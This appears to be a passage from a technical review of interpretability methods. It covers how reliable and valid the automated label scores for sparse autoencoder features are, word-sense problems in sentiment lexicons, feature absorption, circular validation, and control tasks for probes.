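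This test still depends on its settings. On 20 features with known patterns, raising the answer limit from 16 to 512 tokens increased accuracy from 0.17 to 0.97, where guessing would be expected to score 0.20. On the features under study, a simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted was right 36.3% of the time, slightly more often than Claude, at 34.3%. A feature can pass because its examples share an obvious property, even if the judge misses the context that matters to a biologist.

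### Measuring whether a score is reliable

Researchers can measure the reliability of a label score by scoring the same features several times and comparing the results. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The first variance measures how much features differ, and the second measures how much one feature's score changes between tests. Suppose three features score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on one draw of test texts and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 on another. Each score changes by 0.1, and the ICC is 0.95. If the second draw instead gives the same features 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, the average score is unchanged, but the ICC falls to −0.68. The ICC can be negative because the standard estimate of σ²_between subtracts the differences that noise alone would produce.

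By a common convention, an ICC of at least 0.75 is good, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, and anything lower is poor. The ICC can also be low when the features barely differ, because even a little noise then makes up most of the variation.

### The same features, scored again

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, used this method to measure how much label scores depend on arbitrary choices. They studied SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. They aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment and changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

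- the corpus: the Pile (the mixed text on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub
- the draw: five random selections of ten texts from the 100 that activated a feature most
- the explainer, which is the model that writes the label: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording: the original label or one of three paraphrases

The table gives the ICC for each, with Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

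| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Except for fuzzing, the scores stayed largely consistent when only the wording changed. The paraphrases may have made this test too easy, because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored them. With paraphrases by GPT-4o mini, the ICC for purity on Pythia-160M fell from 0.65 to 0.46, but those for simulation and detection remained good. Unlike van der Ben and colleagues, *C²R* changed the scorer, and it found correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 between scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.

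Changing the texts reduced reliability much more. Some disagreement between corpora is legitimate, since a feature for programming comments should behave differently on Wikipedia. But reliability was poor even between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections. Drawing another ten texts from the same hundred doesn't change the feature, so it gives no legitimate reason for disagreement.

Some scores varied between draws even when the label barely changed. For one Pythia-160M feature, all five draws produced a label about algebraic equations, in almost the same words. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 and its purity from 0.30 to 0.79. Across all features, labels from different draws remained similar in meaning, so a researcher can't detect unstable scores by checking whether the labels agree.

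Part of the instability may come from how this study ran its tests. The average simulation score on Pythia-160M was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Random differences between features would almost cancel out in an average over about 240 features, so something must have shifted many scores at once. The averages for the five draws also followed nearly the same pattern on Apertus-8B. One possible cause is that the software picked texts of the same ranks, in the same order, for every feature. The study also prompted the simulator for one number per text instead of one per token, so each correlation was based on far fewer values.

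The ranking of features also changed between runs. A shift that affected all features equally would lower the ICC without changing the ranking. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from each pair of runs, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. They then divided this ratio by the value expected for random lists. With 240 features, two random top-ten lists share 0.4 features on average.

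Across draws, the ratio for simulation was 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.97 on Apertus-8B, so the top ten features from one draw overlapped with those from another no more than expected by chance. For detection the ratio was 2.09 and 0.99, and for purity 1.68 and 2.22. When only the wording changed, the ratio for detection reached 42.87 on Pythia-160M, or about nine shared features out of ten.

A good ICC doesn't guarantee a stable top ten. Detection scores on Pythia-160M had an ICC of 0.75 across explainers, but the two top-ten lists had only about one feature in common. With ten active and ten inactive texts, each wrong answer changes the score by 0.05, so many features tie and small errors determine which ones make the list.

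Fuzzing did badly throughout, although it agreed best with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues. On Pythia-160M its average scores were all between 0.53 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The scorer could hardly distinguish correct markings from incorrect ones, which left few real differences between features to measure. This result is evidence against this version of the test more than against fuzzing in general. Average detection scores were also modest, between 0.60 and 0.70, so it is unclear whether longer tests with stronger labels would be as unstable.

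### Comparing SAE architectures

Researchers often use label scores to argue that one kind of SAE has more interpretable features than another. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore also scored three architectures with the rest of the pipeline fixed, and estimated how much each choice contributed to the variation in scores. Pipeline choices together outweighed architecture for every score and both models. Architecture accounted for at most 3% of the variation, except for detection on Apertus-8B, where it was 15%. There, one SAE averaged 0.70 and the other two averaged 0.62.

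These percentages depend on which alternatives the researchers include, and switching from general text to computer code is a large change. But the draw of texts alone contributed more than architecture in all eight combinations of score and model. It contributed about half of the variation in simulation scores and more than 60% in purity scores, although for detection on Apertus-8B it contributed 17%, only slightly more than architecture. Researchers who score two SAEs on a single draw therefore can't safely attribute a small difference in scores to the SAEs' design.

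Retraining the SAE is another source of instability. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that, on average, 47 of the 50 features most important to GPT-2 had no match in a second SAE training run.

Van der Ben and colleagues stress that they tested reliability, not validity, so even a stable score might not show whether a label is right. For example, a scorer may be able to exploit patterns in the test data without reading the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines this possibility. Van der Ben and colleagues also covered only one scorer and one layer per model.

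They recommend that researchers repeat the scoring with several draws and treat the results with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap between top lists is less than twice that expected by chance. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, the number of texts and how they were selected, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability.

Averaging over draws makes a score more reliable if there is some signal to begin with. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, the average of m draws has a reliability of

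mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the ICC for a single draw. For detection on Pythia-160M, ρ is 0.18, and it would take 14 draws to reach 0.75. For simulation and purity, the estimates are below zero, so the formula gives no number of draws that would be enough. Scoring every feature in an SAE 14 times would be expensive, but someone looking for a regret feature could score them all once, keep a generous list of candidates, and retest only those on many new texts.

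## Words with several senses and features with several triggers

A label's score depends on the test texts partly because a feature may respond to different things in different texts. Word lists have a similar weakness when they contain words with several senses (polysemous words). "Sorry" can express regret ("I'm sorry I lied"), sympathy ("I'm sorry for your loss") or contempt ("a sorry excuse for a car"), and a word count adds all three together.

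### How wrong senses distort a count

If "sorry" expressed regret in 60% of its uses in every forum, counting the word would overstate regret everywhere but still rank the forums correctly. If the share varied at random, the count would be noisier, and links between regret and anything else would look weaker than they are. The worst case is a share that differs between the groups a researcher wants to compare. Suppose "sorry" appears 1,000 times per million words in a gambling forum and 1,500 times in a bereavement forum. If 80% of the uses in the gambling forum express regret but only 20% of those in the bereavement forum do, the gambling forum has more regretful uses (800 against 300), even though its word count is lower.

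### Negative words in company filings

In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) measured this kind of damage in finance, where researchers often scored the tone of business texts with the General Inquirer's list of negative words. They applied the list, with inflected forms added, to 50,115 annual reports that 8,341 companies filed with the US securities regulator between 1994 and 2008.

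Words that are typically not negative in finance made up 73.8% of the occurrences that the list counted as negative. "Tax" and "costs" alone made up 9.4% of the count, and "liability" and "liabilities" another 4.1%. In everyday English a liability is often a drawback, but on a balance sheet it is something the company owes. "Vice" appeared mostly in references to vice presidents, and "board" in references to boards of directors.

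Words like "tax" mainly add noise, because nearly every company uses them. Other words can introduce bias because they identify an industry. "Mine" was the most common "negative" word in reports from coal and precious metals companies, and "cancer" was among the top ten for drug companies. In the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, "mine" accounted for over a quarter of the negative count. A researcher who used this list to compare industries would rate mining companies' reports as more negative because they mention mines.

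Loughran and McDonald then made their own list of 2,337 words that are usually negative in finance. About half of them are also on the general list, and the additions include "restated", "litigation" and "felony". To compare the two lists, they tested whether companies with more negative words in their reports had lower stock returns, relative to the market, over the four days starting with the filing date. The link was statistically significant with the finance list (t = −2.64) but not with the general list (t = −1.35; values beyond about ±2 usually count as significant).

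Weighting the words removed most of this difference. Instead of simply counting each word, Loughran and McDonald gave it the weight

w = [(1 + log tf) / (1 + log a)] · log(N / df)

Here tf is how often the word occurs in the report, a adjusts for the report's length, N is the number of reports, and df is the number that contain the word. The last factor is about 0.11 for a word in 90% of the reports and about 8.5 for a word in ten. With these weights, the two lists did about equally well (t = −3.16 for the general list and −3.11 for the finance list).

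The weights work here because the most damaging words, such as "tax", appear in almost every report. They are less suited to a word like "mine", which appears in fewer reports and so gets more weight from the last factor. The links to returns were also weak. The analysis explained only about 2.5% of the variation in returns, even with company size, industry and other factors included. The experiment therefore shows that wrong senses can hide a weak relationship, but it does not show that a good word list is very useful for predicting stock prices.

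Diction, another general-purpose dictionary, has a similar problem to the General Inquirer. In *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis*, Loughran and McDonald (2015) judged that about 83% of Diction's optimistic words and 70% of its pessimistic words in company reports were probably misclassified. "Not" and "no" made up over 45% of the pessimistic count.

### Words that change their meaning

A word list that works for one period can fail in another. Tahmasebi, Borin and Jatowt (2018), in *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, distinguish changes in what a word means from changes in which word expresses a meaning. "Gay" gained the sense "homosexual" and has largely lost the sense "cheerful". "Nice" once meant "foolish", and "foolish" later replaced it in that sense. A list for cheerfulness that includes "gay" will therefore count unrelated uses in recent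 texts, and a list for foolishness that omits "nice" will miss some references to foolishness in old texts.

Software can compare the words that appear near a given word in two periods and flag the word if its meaning may have changed. In one study that Tahmasebi and colleagues describe, Gulordava and Baroni did this for 10,000 randomly chosen words in books from 1960–1964 and 1995–1999. Only 1.6% of the words had a similarity below 0.2 between the two periods. Five people rated how much the meanings of 100 of the words had changed, and their ratings correlated with the method's results at 0.445 at best. The method can therefore suggest which words to check, but the correlation is too low for it to replace checking them.

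Another method, by Sagi, Kaufmann and Clark, measures how similar a word's contexts are to each other. If the contexts become more varied, the word may have gained a sense. But the method doesn't identify the new sense, and a change in the corpus's mix of genres can also make the contexts more varied.

Humanities scholars who study a concept across long periods can look up which words expressed it in each one, as Heuser and Le-Khac did with a historical thesaurus. When no such reference work exists, a word's neighbors in each period give some indication of its meaning. Rodda, Senaldi and Lenci examined the neighbors of 50 words in ancient Greek texts from before and after the rise of Christianity, which they expected to have changed the vocabulary. A scholar who uses a different list for each period also has to show that a rise or fall in the total doesn't simply come from switching lists,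 for example by plotting the words separately.

### Reading uses in context

The standard remedy for polysemy is to read a random sample of a word's uses in context, perhaps 50, and mark whether each has the intended sense. If 40 of 50 uses of "sorry" express regret, the estimated share is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The researcher can then keep the word, drop it, or count it only in certain phrases, such as "sorry I". Dropping it is safe only if other words on the list cover the same texts.

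Each group or period in a comparison needs its own sample. A single sample pooled from the two forums in the example would give a share of about 44% and hide the difference that reverses the ranking.

Checking which senses a lexicon's words are used in takes less work than the lexicon's length suggests, because a few words usually account for most of the count. The general list had 4,187 entries with inflected forms, but the 30 most frequent made up 58.7% of its occurrences in the company reports. Those 30 could have been checked by reading 50 uses of each, or 1,500 in total. For their own list, Loughran and McDonald considered the most likely usage of every word that appeared in at least 5% of the reports. This removes words like "tax", but it doesn't measure how often the remaining words are used in another sense.

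### What the strongest examples leave out

Researchers can check a feature similarly, by reading the texts that activate it. But if they read only the texts that activate it most strongly, they may see only one of its triggers. Suppose a feature is strongly active on 500 apologies and weakly active on 9,500 passages about deliveries and refunds. The 20 strongest examples will all be apologies, so a language model that reads them will label the feature "apologies", which describes only 5% of the passages that activate it.

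In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning that a neuron's strongest examples can suggest a clear but misleading label if they all come from one dataset. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

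To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. They also found one in 27 of 33 sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the model's activations and not expected to represent a concept. A pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a meaning. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

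Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of the model's activation space. Sentences at the far end of any direction tend to lie close together, and sentences that lie close together tend to be similar. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the pattern in the top sentences differs between datasets. The annotators also contributed to the effect, because some found patterns much more readily than others.

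They recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets. Later researchers, including Paulo and colleagues, also began to sample the whole range of activation strengths. In the example above, a few passages from the lower part of the range would reveal the deliveries and refunds.

Several datasets are still needed even when sentences are sampled from the whole range of activations, because a pattern that holds across that range may be specific to one dataset. In another analysis of BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups, from weakest to strongest activation, and counted common words in each. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency across the groups. Only 1.9% did so in all four datasets.

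### A test with polysemous words

Researchers developed SAEs partly to replace polysemantic neurons with features that have one meaning each. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works on words with several senses. The test has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the other half. One pair contrasts the space in which astronauts walk with the space between someone's teeth.

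The test takes two sentences that share a word and finds the SAE feature most active on that word in each. The two features should be the same if the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and different if it does not. The test needs both kinds of pair because an SAE whose features were active at random would almost always give different features, whether or not the meanings differed.

In GPT-2 Small, larger SAEs did better, up to about 64 times as many features as activation dimensions. TopK and JumpReLU, two newer designs that aim for better reconstructions with fewer active features, had lower F1 scores than the older ReLU design. The training objective is therefore not a reliable guide to whether features separate meanings. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, cite theoretical work by Mencattini and colleagues that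 supports this conclusion, finding that forcing features to have single meanings makes reconstructions worse and requires more active features.

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active feature doesn't always represent the word's meaning. For "ball" in the sense of a formal dance, the most active feature most strongly promoted the token "oons", which completes "balloons". The test also covers only one word at a time, so a feature that separates two senses of "space" could still be active on something unrelated.

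The scores also depend on how finely the dataset divides words into senses. It treats an open space in the jungle and the space between someone's teeth as the same sense, so an SAE with one feature for clearings and another for small gaps would lose points. Tahmasebi and colleagues point out that no language has a single correct list of senses, because some dictionary makers prefer broad senses and others narrow ones.

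### Splitting and absorption

SAEs also vary in how finely they divide concepts. In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small SAE has several in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens that start with a capital "L" and another for those that start with a lowercase "l". They don't consider this a serious problem, because a researcher can find both features and use them together.

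Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, feature 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It is active on most such tokens but not on "short". Feature 1085 is active on "short" and its variants, and its direction contains a component of the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as large as in feature 6510. But feature 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 is on other S-words, so it contributes about the same amount of "starts with S".

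To check this, Chanin and colleagues prompted the model for the first letter of "short". Zeroing feature 1085 lowered the model's score for "S" relative to other letters far more than zeroing any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085, zeroing the rest no longer had a significant effect, so this specific feature had absorbed part of the general "starts with S" feature.

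Absorption follows from the penalty that keeps most features inactive. Suppose the activations for "short" are s + t, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word itself, both of length 1 and at right angles. Two separate features would each have a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single feature with the direction (s + t)/√2 gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, for a penalty of 1.41. Since "short" always starts with "S", combining them loses no information. *C²R* proves that penalties of this kind favor absorption more generally, as do designs that limit the number of active features, because one active feature then replaces two.

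Chanin and colleagues confirmed the role of this overlap using artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with a more common one, the SAE feature for the common one failed to activate in exactly those cases. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more frequent in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active features. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases in which the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly activates in its place.

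Something similar could happen to a regret feature. If the SAE also had a feature for apologies about lateness, the regret feature might not activate on "Sorry I missed the train". Every text that did activate it would still fit the label "expressions of regret", so reading more of those texts would never reveal that it misses some apologies.

*C²R* reduces splitting and absorption by adding a penalty for spreading a concept over features with similar directions. Its mathematical guarantee depends on a condition that held in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption cases examined. Researchers can also combine features from an existing SAE. On photos of birds, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that groups of features matched annotated attributes better than single features did. Combining features doesn't help if the SAE has no feature for a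 rare concept. In one case, none of the four photos retrieved for purple underparts showed a bird with purple underparts.

### How often features miss similar texts

Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity, where a feature often fails to activate on texts similar to those that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured sensitivity without labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini the ten passages that activate it most strongly and five other activating passages, chosen with a preference for stronger activation. The model wrote ten similar texts, and the feature's sensitivity was the share that activated it.

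They left out labels because, when a feature fails to respond to a text written from its label, the feature may have gaps or the label may be too broad. In early trials, showing the model an automatically written label made its texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most of the tested features had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the ten new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Chance explains some of the 82, because a feature that is active on 80% of similar texts in the long run would be active on five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time. It would almost never be active on two or fewer, so the 23 features very probably do miss many similar texts.

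The low scores could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable texts. To check, human annotators compared 62 texts that failed to activate a feature with passages that did activate it. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from those passages, compared with 83% of real activating passages. They considered only one of the failed texts unrelated.

Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. These figures may be too high, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often stopped responding when the passages were shortened. This removed 51% of the features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest. Features that depend on a long context may have more gaps than the ones that remained. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) documents a related problem, features that disappear between inputs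 with consistent meanings, in models from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 3 27B.

### Triggers without a dictionary

A lexicon builder who wants to check the senses of "sorry" can start with a dictionary. Dictionaries divide senses differently, but they rarely omit a common one. No reference work lists what activates a feature, and its triggers may have nothing in common that a person would think to look for. For example, InterpAgent found that a feature labeled as being about knowledge and technology also responded to informal French.

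Random sampling can limit how much of a feature's activity comes from undiscovered triggers. If triggers that don't fit the label account for 3% of the passages that activate the feature, a random sample of 100 of those passages has only about a 5% chance of missing them all. This holds only for the corpus that supplied the passages, and the sample can easily miss rarer triggers.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds artificial activations from 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in hierarchies like "starts with S" and "short", so it can calculate what share of a concept's occurrences an SAE feature detects. This helps researchers compare ways of training SAEs, but not check a particular feature in a real language model.

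Gaps are also easier to find in a lexicon than in a feature. A listed word counts every time it appears, so a lexicon builder can see from the list which expressions it will miss. You can't tell from a feature's label which texts the feature will miss, so researchers need a separate way to identify texts that should activate it. Chanin and colleagues could do this because a token's spelling determines its first letter, but for a concept like regret, someone has to read the texts and decide which ones express it.

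## Circular validation of lexicons, labels and probes

Validation is circular when a test's material or answers come from the same source as the measure, so passing the test shows little. Suppose a researcher grows a regret lexicon from "sorry" and "regret", then tests it on posts found by searching for those two words. The lexicon will catch nearly all of them, but this doesn't show whether it would catch regret expressed in other words, as in the post by the student who cheated in geometry.

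### How a measure gets into its own test

The simplest mistake is to test a measure on the examples that produced it. Antoniak and Mimno's separation score does this, which helps explain how a meaningless pair of lists could get a perfect score. Feature labels can have the same problem. Xupeng Chen found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that delphi, EleutherAI's labeling software, used the same random seed to pick examples for the label and for the test. As a result, 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature had also been used to write its label. If a label fits all 10 of those but only 70% of the other 40, its measured accuracy is 76%.

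A test also shows little if it repeats the criterion used to build the measure. Suppose a researcher adds every word with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to the average of the seeds, then reports the list's average similarity as evidence that the words belong together. That figure has to be at least 0.6, whatever the words mean. Similarly, SAE training minimizes reconstruction error, so good reconstruction shows that training worked, but not that the features match concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two setups, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

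Two measures can also agree because they share an origin. Lexicoder's scores will correlate with those of the older lists it merges, partly because they count the same words. Suppose the shared words contribute a variance of 4 to each score, each list's other words contribute a variance of 1, and all these counts are independent. The 
correlation is then 4/5 = 0.8, even if neither list measures sentiment. Empath's close match with LIWC has a similar weakness, because Empath's builders had tuned it to reproduce LIWC. The agreement between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 as scorers in *C²R* has this weakness too, because two models from one company may make the same mistakes.

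When one person chooses the seeds, removes words that look wrong and codes the test posts, a gap in that person's idea of regret affects every step. The same can happen when one language model writes the examples and the labels, then judges the test cases. If the model doesn't classify missed chances as regret, it may write no examples of them, leave them out of the label and reject them in the test. A bias shared by the writing and scoring steps may explain why van der Ben and colleagues got more consistent purity scores when Gemini Flash scored its own paraphrases. Korznikov and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini's labels with a separate instance of the same model. The second instance doesn't see the first conversation, but this doesn't remove biases that both instances share.

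Finally, the layout of a test can reveal the labels. If coders receive posts sorted by lexicon score, they can guess which ones the researcher expects to be regretful. Likewise, in the regret data of Cui and colleagues, a rule that used only the order of the answers could tell the first answers from the final ones.

### A test that a rule can pass without the label

Xupeng Chen examined 1,001 runs of fuzzing, the test in which a language model judges whether marked tokens fit a label. Neuronpedia had stored these runs for 500 random features of an SAE for GPT-2 Small. Each feature had about 20 passages that activated it and five that didn't. Balanced accuracy averages the share of active passages accepted and the share of inactive ones rejected, so guessing would score 0.5. The language models scored 0.838 on average. A rule that accepted a passage whenever its center token was marked, without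 using the label or the text, scored 0.979.

The rule works because of how the software prepares the passages. It cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which puts the peak on the ninth token, the center, in 91.3% of cases. It then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the peak, so the marks nearly always include the center. For inactive passages, it picks positions at random but resets the random number generator to the same state each time. The marks therefore fall on the same positions in every inactive passage for a feature, and almost never on the center.

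The number of marks also shows whether a passage is active. Inactive passages average 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9, because the software sets the number of marks on an inactive passage by counting every active token, including tokens too weak to be marked in an active passage. A rule that uses only the number of marks scored 0.969.

Xupeng Chen also gives the highest score that any rule can reach by looking only at the marks:

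balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + D) / 2

D is the largest difference, across all properties of the marks, between how often a property occurs in active passages and how often it occurs in inactive ones. If the center is marked in 95% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones, the difference is 0.90, and a rule that checks the center scores 0.95. If the marks were distributed the same way in both groups, D would be 0 and no rule based only on the marks could beat guessing. Test builders could make D 0 by giving each inactive passage the marks from a randomly chosen active one, but Chen did not try this.

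Other tests had different shortcuts. The last row of the table shows correlations between predicted and actual activity, and the other rows show balanced accuracy.

| Test items | What the rule checks | Rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 Small | Whether the center token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | How many tokens are marked | 0.981 | 0.794 |
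| Current version of delphi | Whether the 25th of 32 tokens is unmarked | 0.978 | not tested |
| OpenAI's simulation test | Whether the passage is among the first five listed | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The Gemma row covers only 12 features. The files in OpenAI's test list each neuron's five most active passages first, but GPT-4 didn't see this order when it made its predictions.

### What shuffled labels and random windows showed

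Even if the data contain a shortcut, the language model that does the scoring may not use it. One test is to shuffle the labels, so that the model gets each feature's passages with another feature's label. If the score barely changes, the labels contributed little to it.

Xupeng Chen applied this test to new passages, which were 64-token windows of web text for 49 features. Each was cut so that the peak fell at a random position, which removed the position shortcut. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from fixed answer options instead of writing text. The correlation between Jev's predictions and the actual activity was 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. Always predicting activity at the single best position scored 0.015, so both models used the labels. However, a rule that used the true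 activations to choose the best position for each feature scored 0.171. Jev beat this rule on 38 of the 49 features, and Llama on only 25.

Shuffling is a lenient test because a random label often fits poorly. A feature for regret will usually fit "expressions of regret" better than "Python code", but it might fit "polite apologies" just as well. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore consider it stronger evidence when a label also distinguishes a feature from similar ones.

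Shortcuts do more harm when a model learns from the test data. Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's passages, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on held-out features. The same model trained without labels reached 0.438, or 83% of that. On the random windows, the scorer trained with labels fell to 0.193.

The experiments don't show that published rankings of features are wrong. Jev's scores were lower on the random windows than on Neuronpedia's passages for 44 of 49 features, but the two rankings were similar (rank correlation 0.732). Using a decision rule fixed in advance, Chen concluded that the data did not show that the shortcut had changed the ranking. In simulations, this rule reliably detected a problem only when layout made up about 60% to 70% of the score, so smaller changes in ranking could have gone unnoticed. The random windows were also longer and had a different mix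 of active and inactive passages, so the fall in scores may not come from the shortcut alone.

The language models also rarely followed the center token when doing so would have given the wrong answer. On the first 50 features, three models each accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active passages with an unmarked center and rejected all five inactive passages with a marked center. But 16 passages per model are too few to establish whether the models relied on the center token, and Chen could not rule out that they used the number of marks.

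The figure of 0.979 also depends on reconstructed marks. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version of the software had produced them. If the positions in the inactive passages had been fully random, the center rule would average 0.880 and would beat the language models on 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not significantly more than half. The result for the number of marks doesn't depend on these positions. Neuronpedia is the only source of stored runs on this scale that Chen found, and those runs all come from one SAE.

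### Random labels for probes

A probe can reach high accuracy by memorizing the words in its training data. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map "walk" to "verb" without using anything the model represents about grammar. If "walk" also appears in the test sentences, the probe will usually be right.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict 45 parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Since these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy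 on the control task. The table gives all three in percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the largest one can memorize far more. Its accuracy is therefore the weakest evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It may be more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

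In the control task, each word must keep the same random tag wherever it appears. If the tag changed with each occurrence, no probe could beat guessing on unseen text, and the test would not show how much the probe can memorize. A regret probe classifies whole posts, which seldom repeat, so its control task must assign random labels by some other property that training and test posts share. For example, a researcher could give each author a random label and put posts by the same authors in both sets. If a probe can learn those labels, some of its accuracy on regret may come from recognizing authors who often write about it.

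Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction behind control tasks. They treat probing as a way to estimate how much information the activations R contain about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's errors can make the activations seem to contain less information about the tag than they do but, apart from sampling error, not more. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the most accurate probe, however complex. They also point out that the activations can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does, because the model computes the activations from the sentence.

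As a baseline, Pimentel and colleagues used the identity of the word alone and estimated how much more information the activations contain. For parts of speech, they found a gain from BERT's activations in only five of 11 languages, so the word without its context provides most of what a probe needs for this task. Hewitt and Liang would attribute high accuracy on such a task partly to memorization, while Pimentel and colleagues would say that the task isn't very informative. On either view, accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model represents grammar.

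Another objection is that the activations, as well as the probe, affect how easy it is to memorize random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on these labels fell substantially when the activations came from a random model. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations. This penalizes a probe that needs a lot of data or capacity, without requiring its size to be tuned for selectivity.

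### Networks that have learned nothing

Feature labels can score well even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of them with random weights. Some copies had every weight replaced with noise, some kept the trained token embeddings, and some used the weights from before training. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

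In many settings, especially with the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues also replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with new random numbers every time the token appeared, so the input no longer identified the word. Scores then fell to near chance.

A random network still passes on information about which word it received. In an untrained copy of the largest model, one feature responded to the word "papers" and another to "trainers". A label that names the word is correct and deserves a high score, but that score is not evidence that the network learned a concept.

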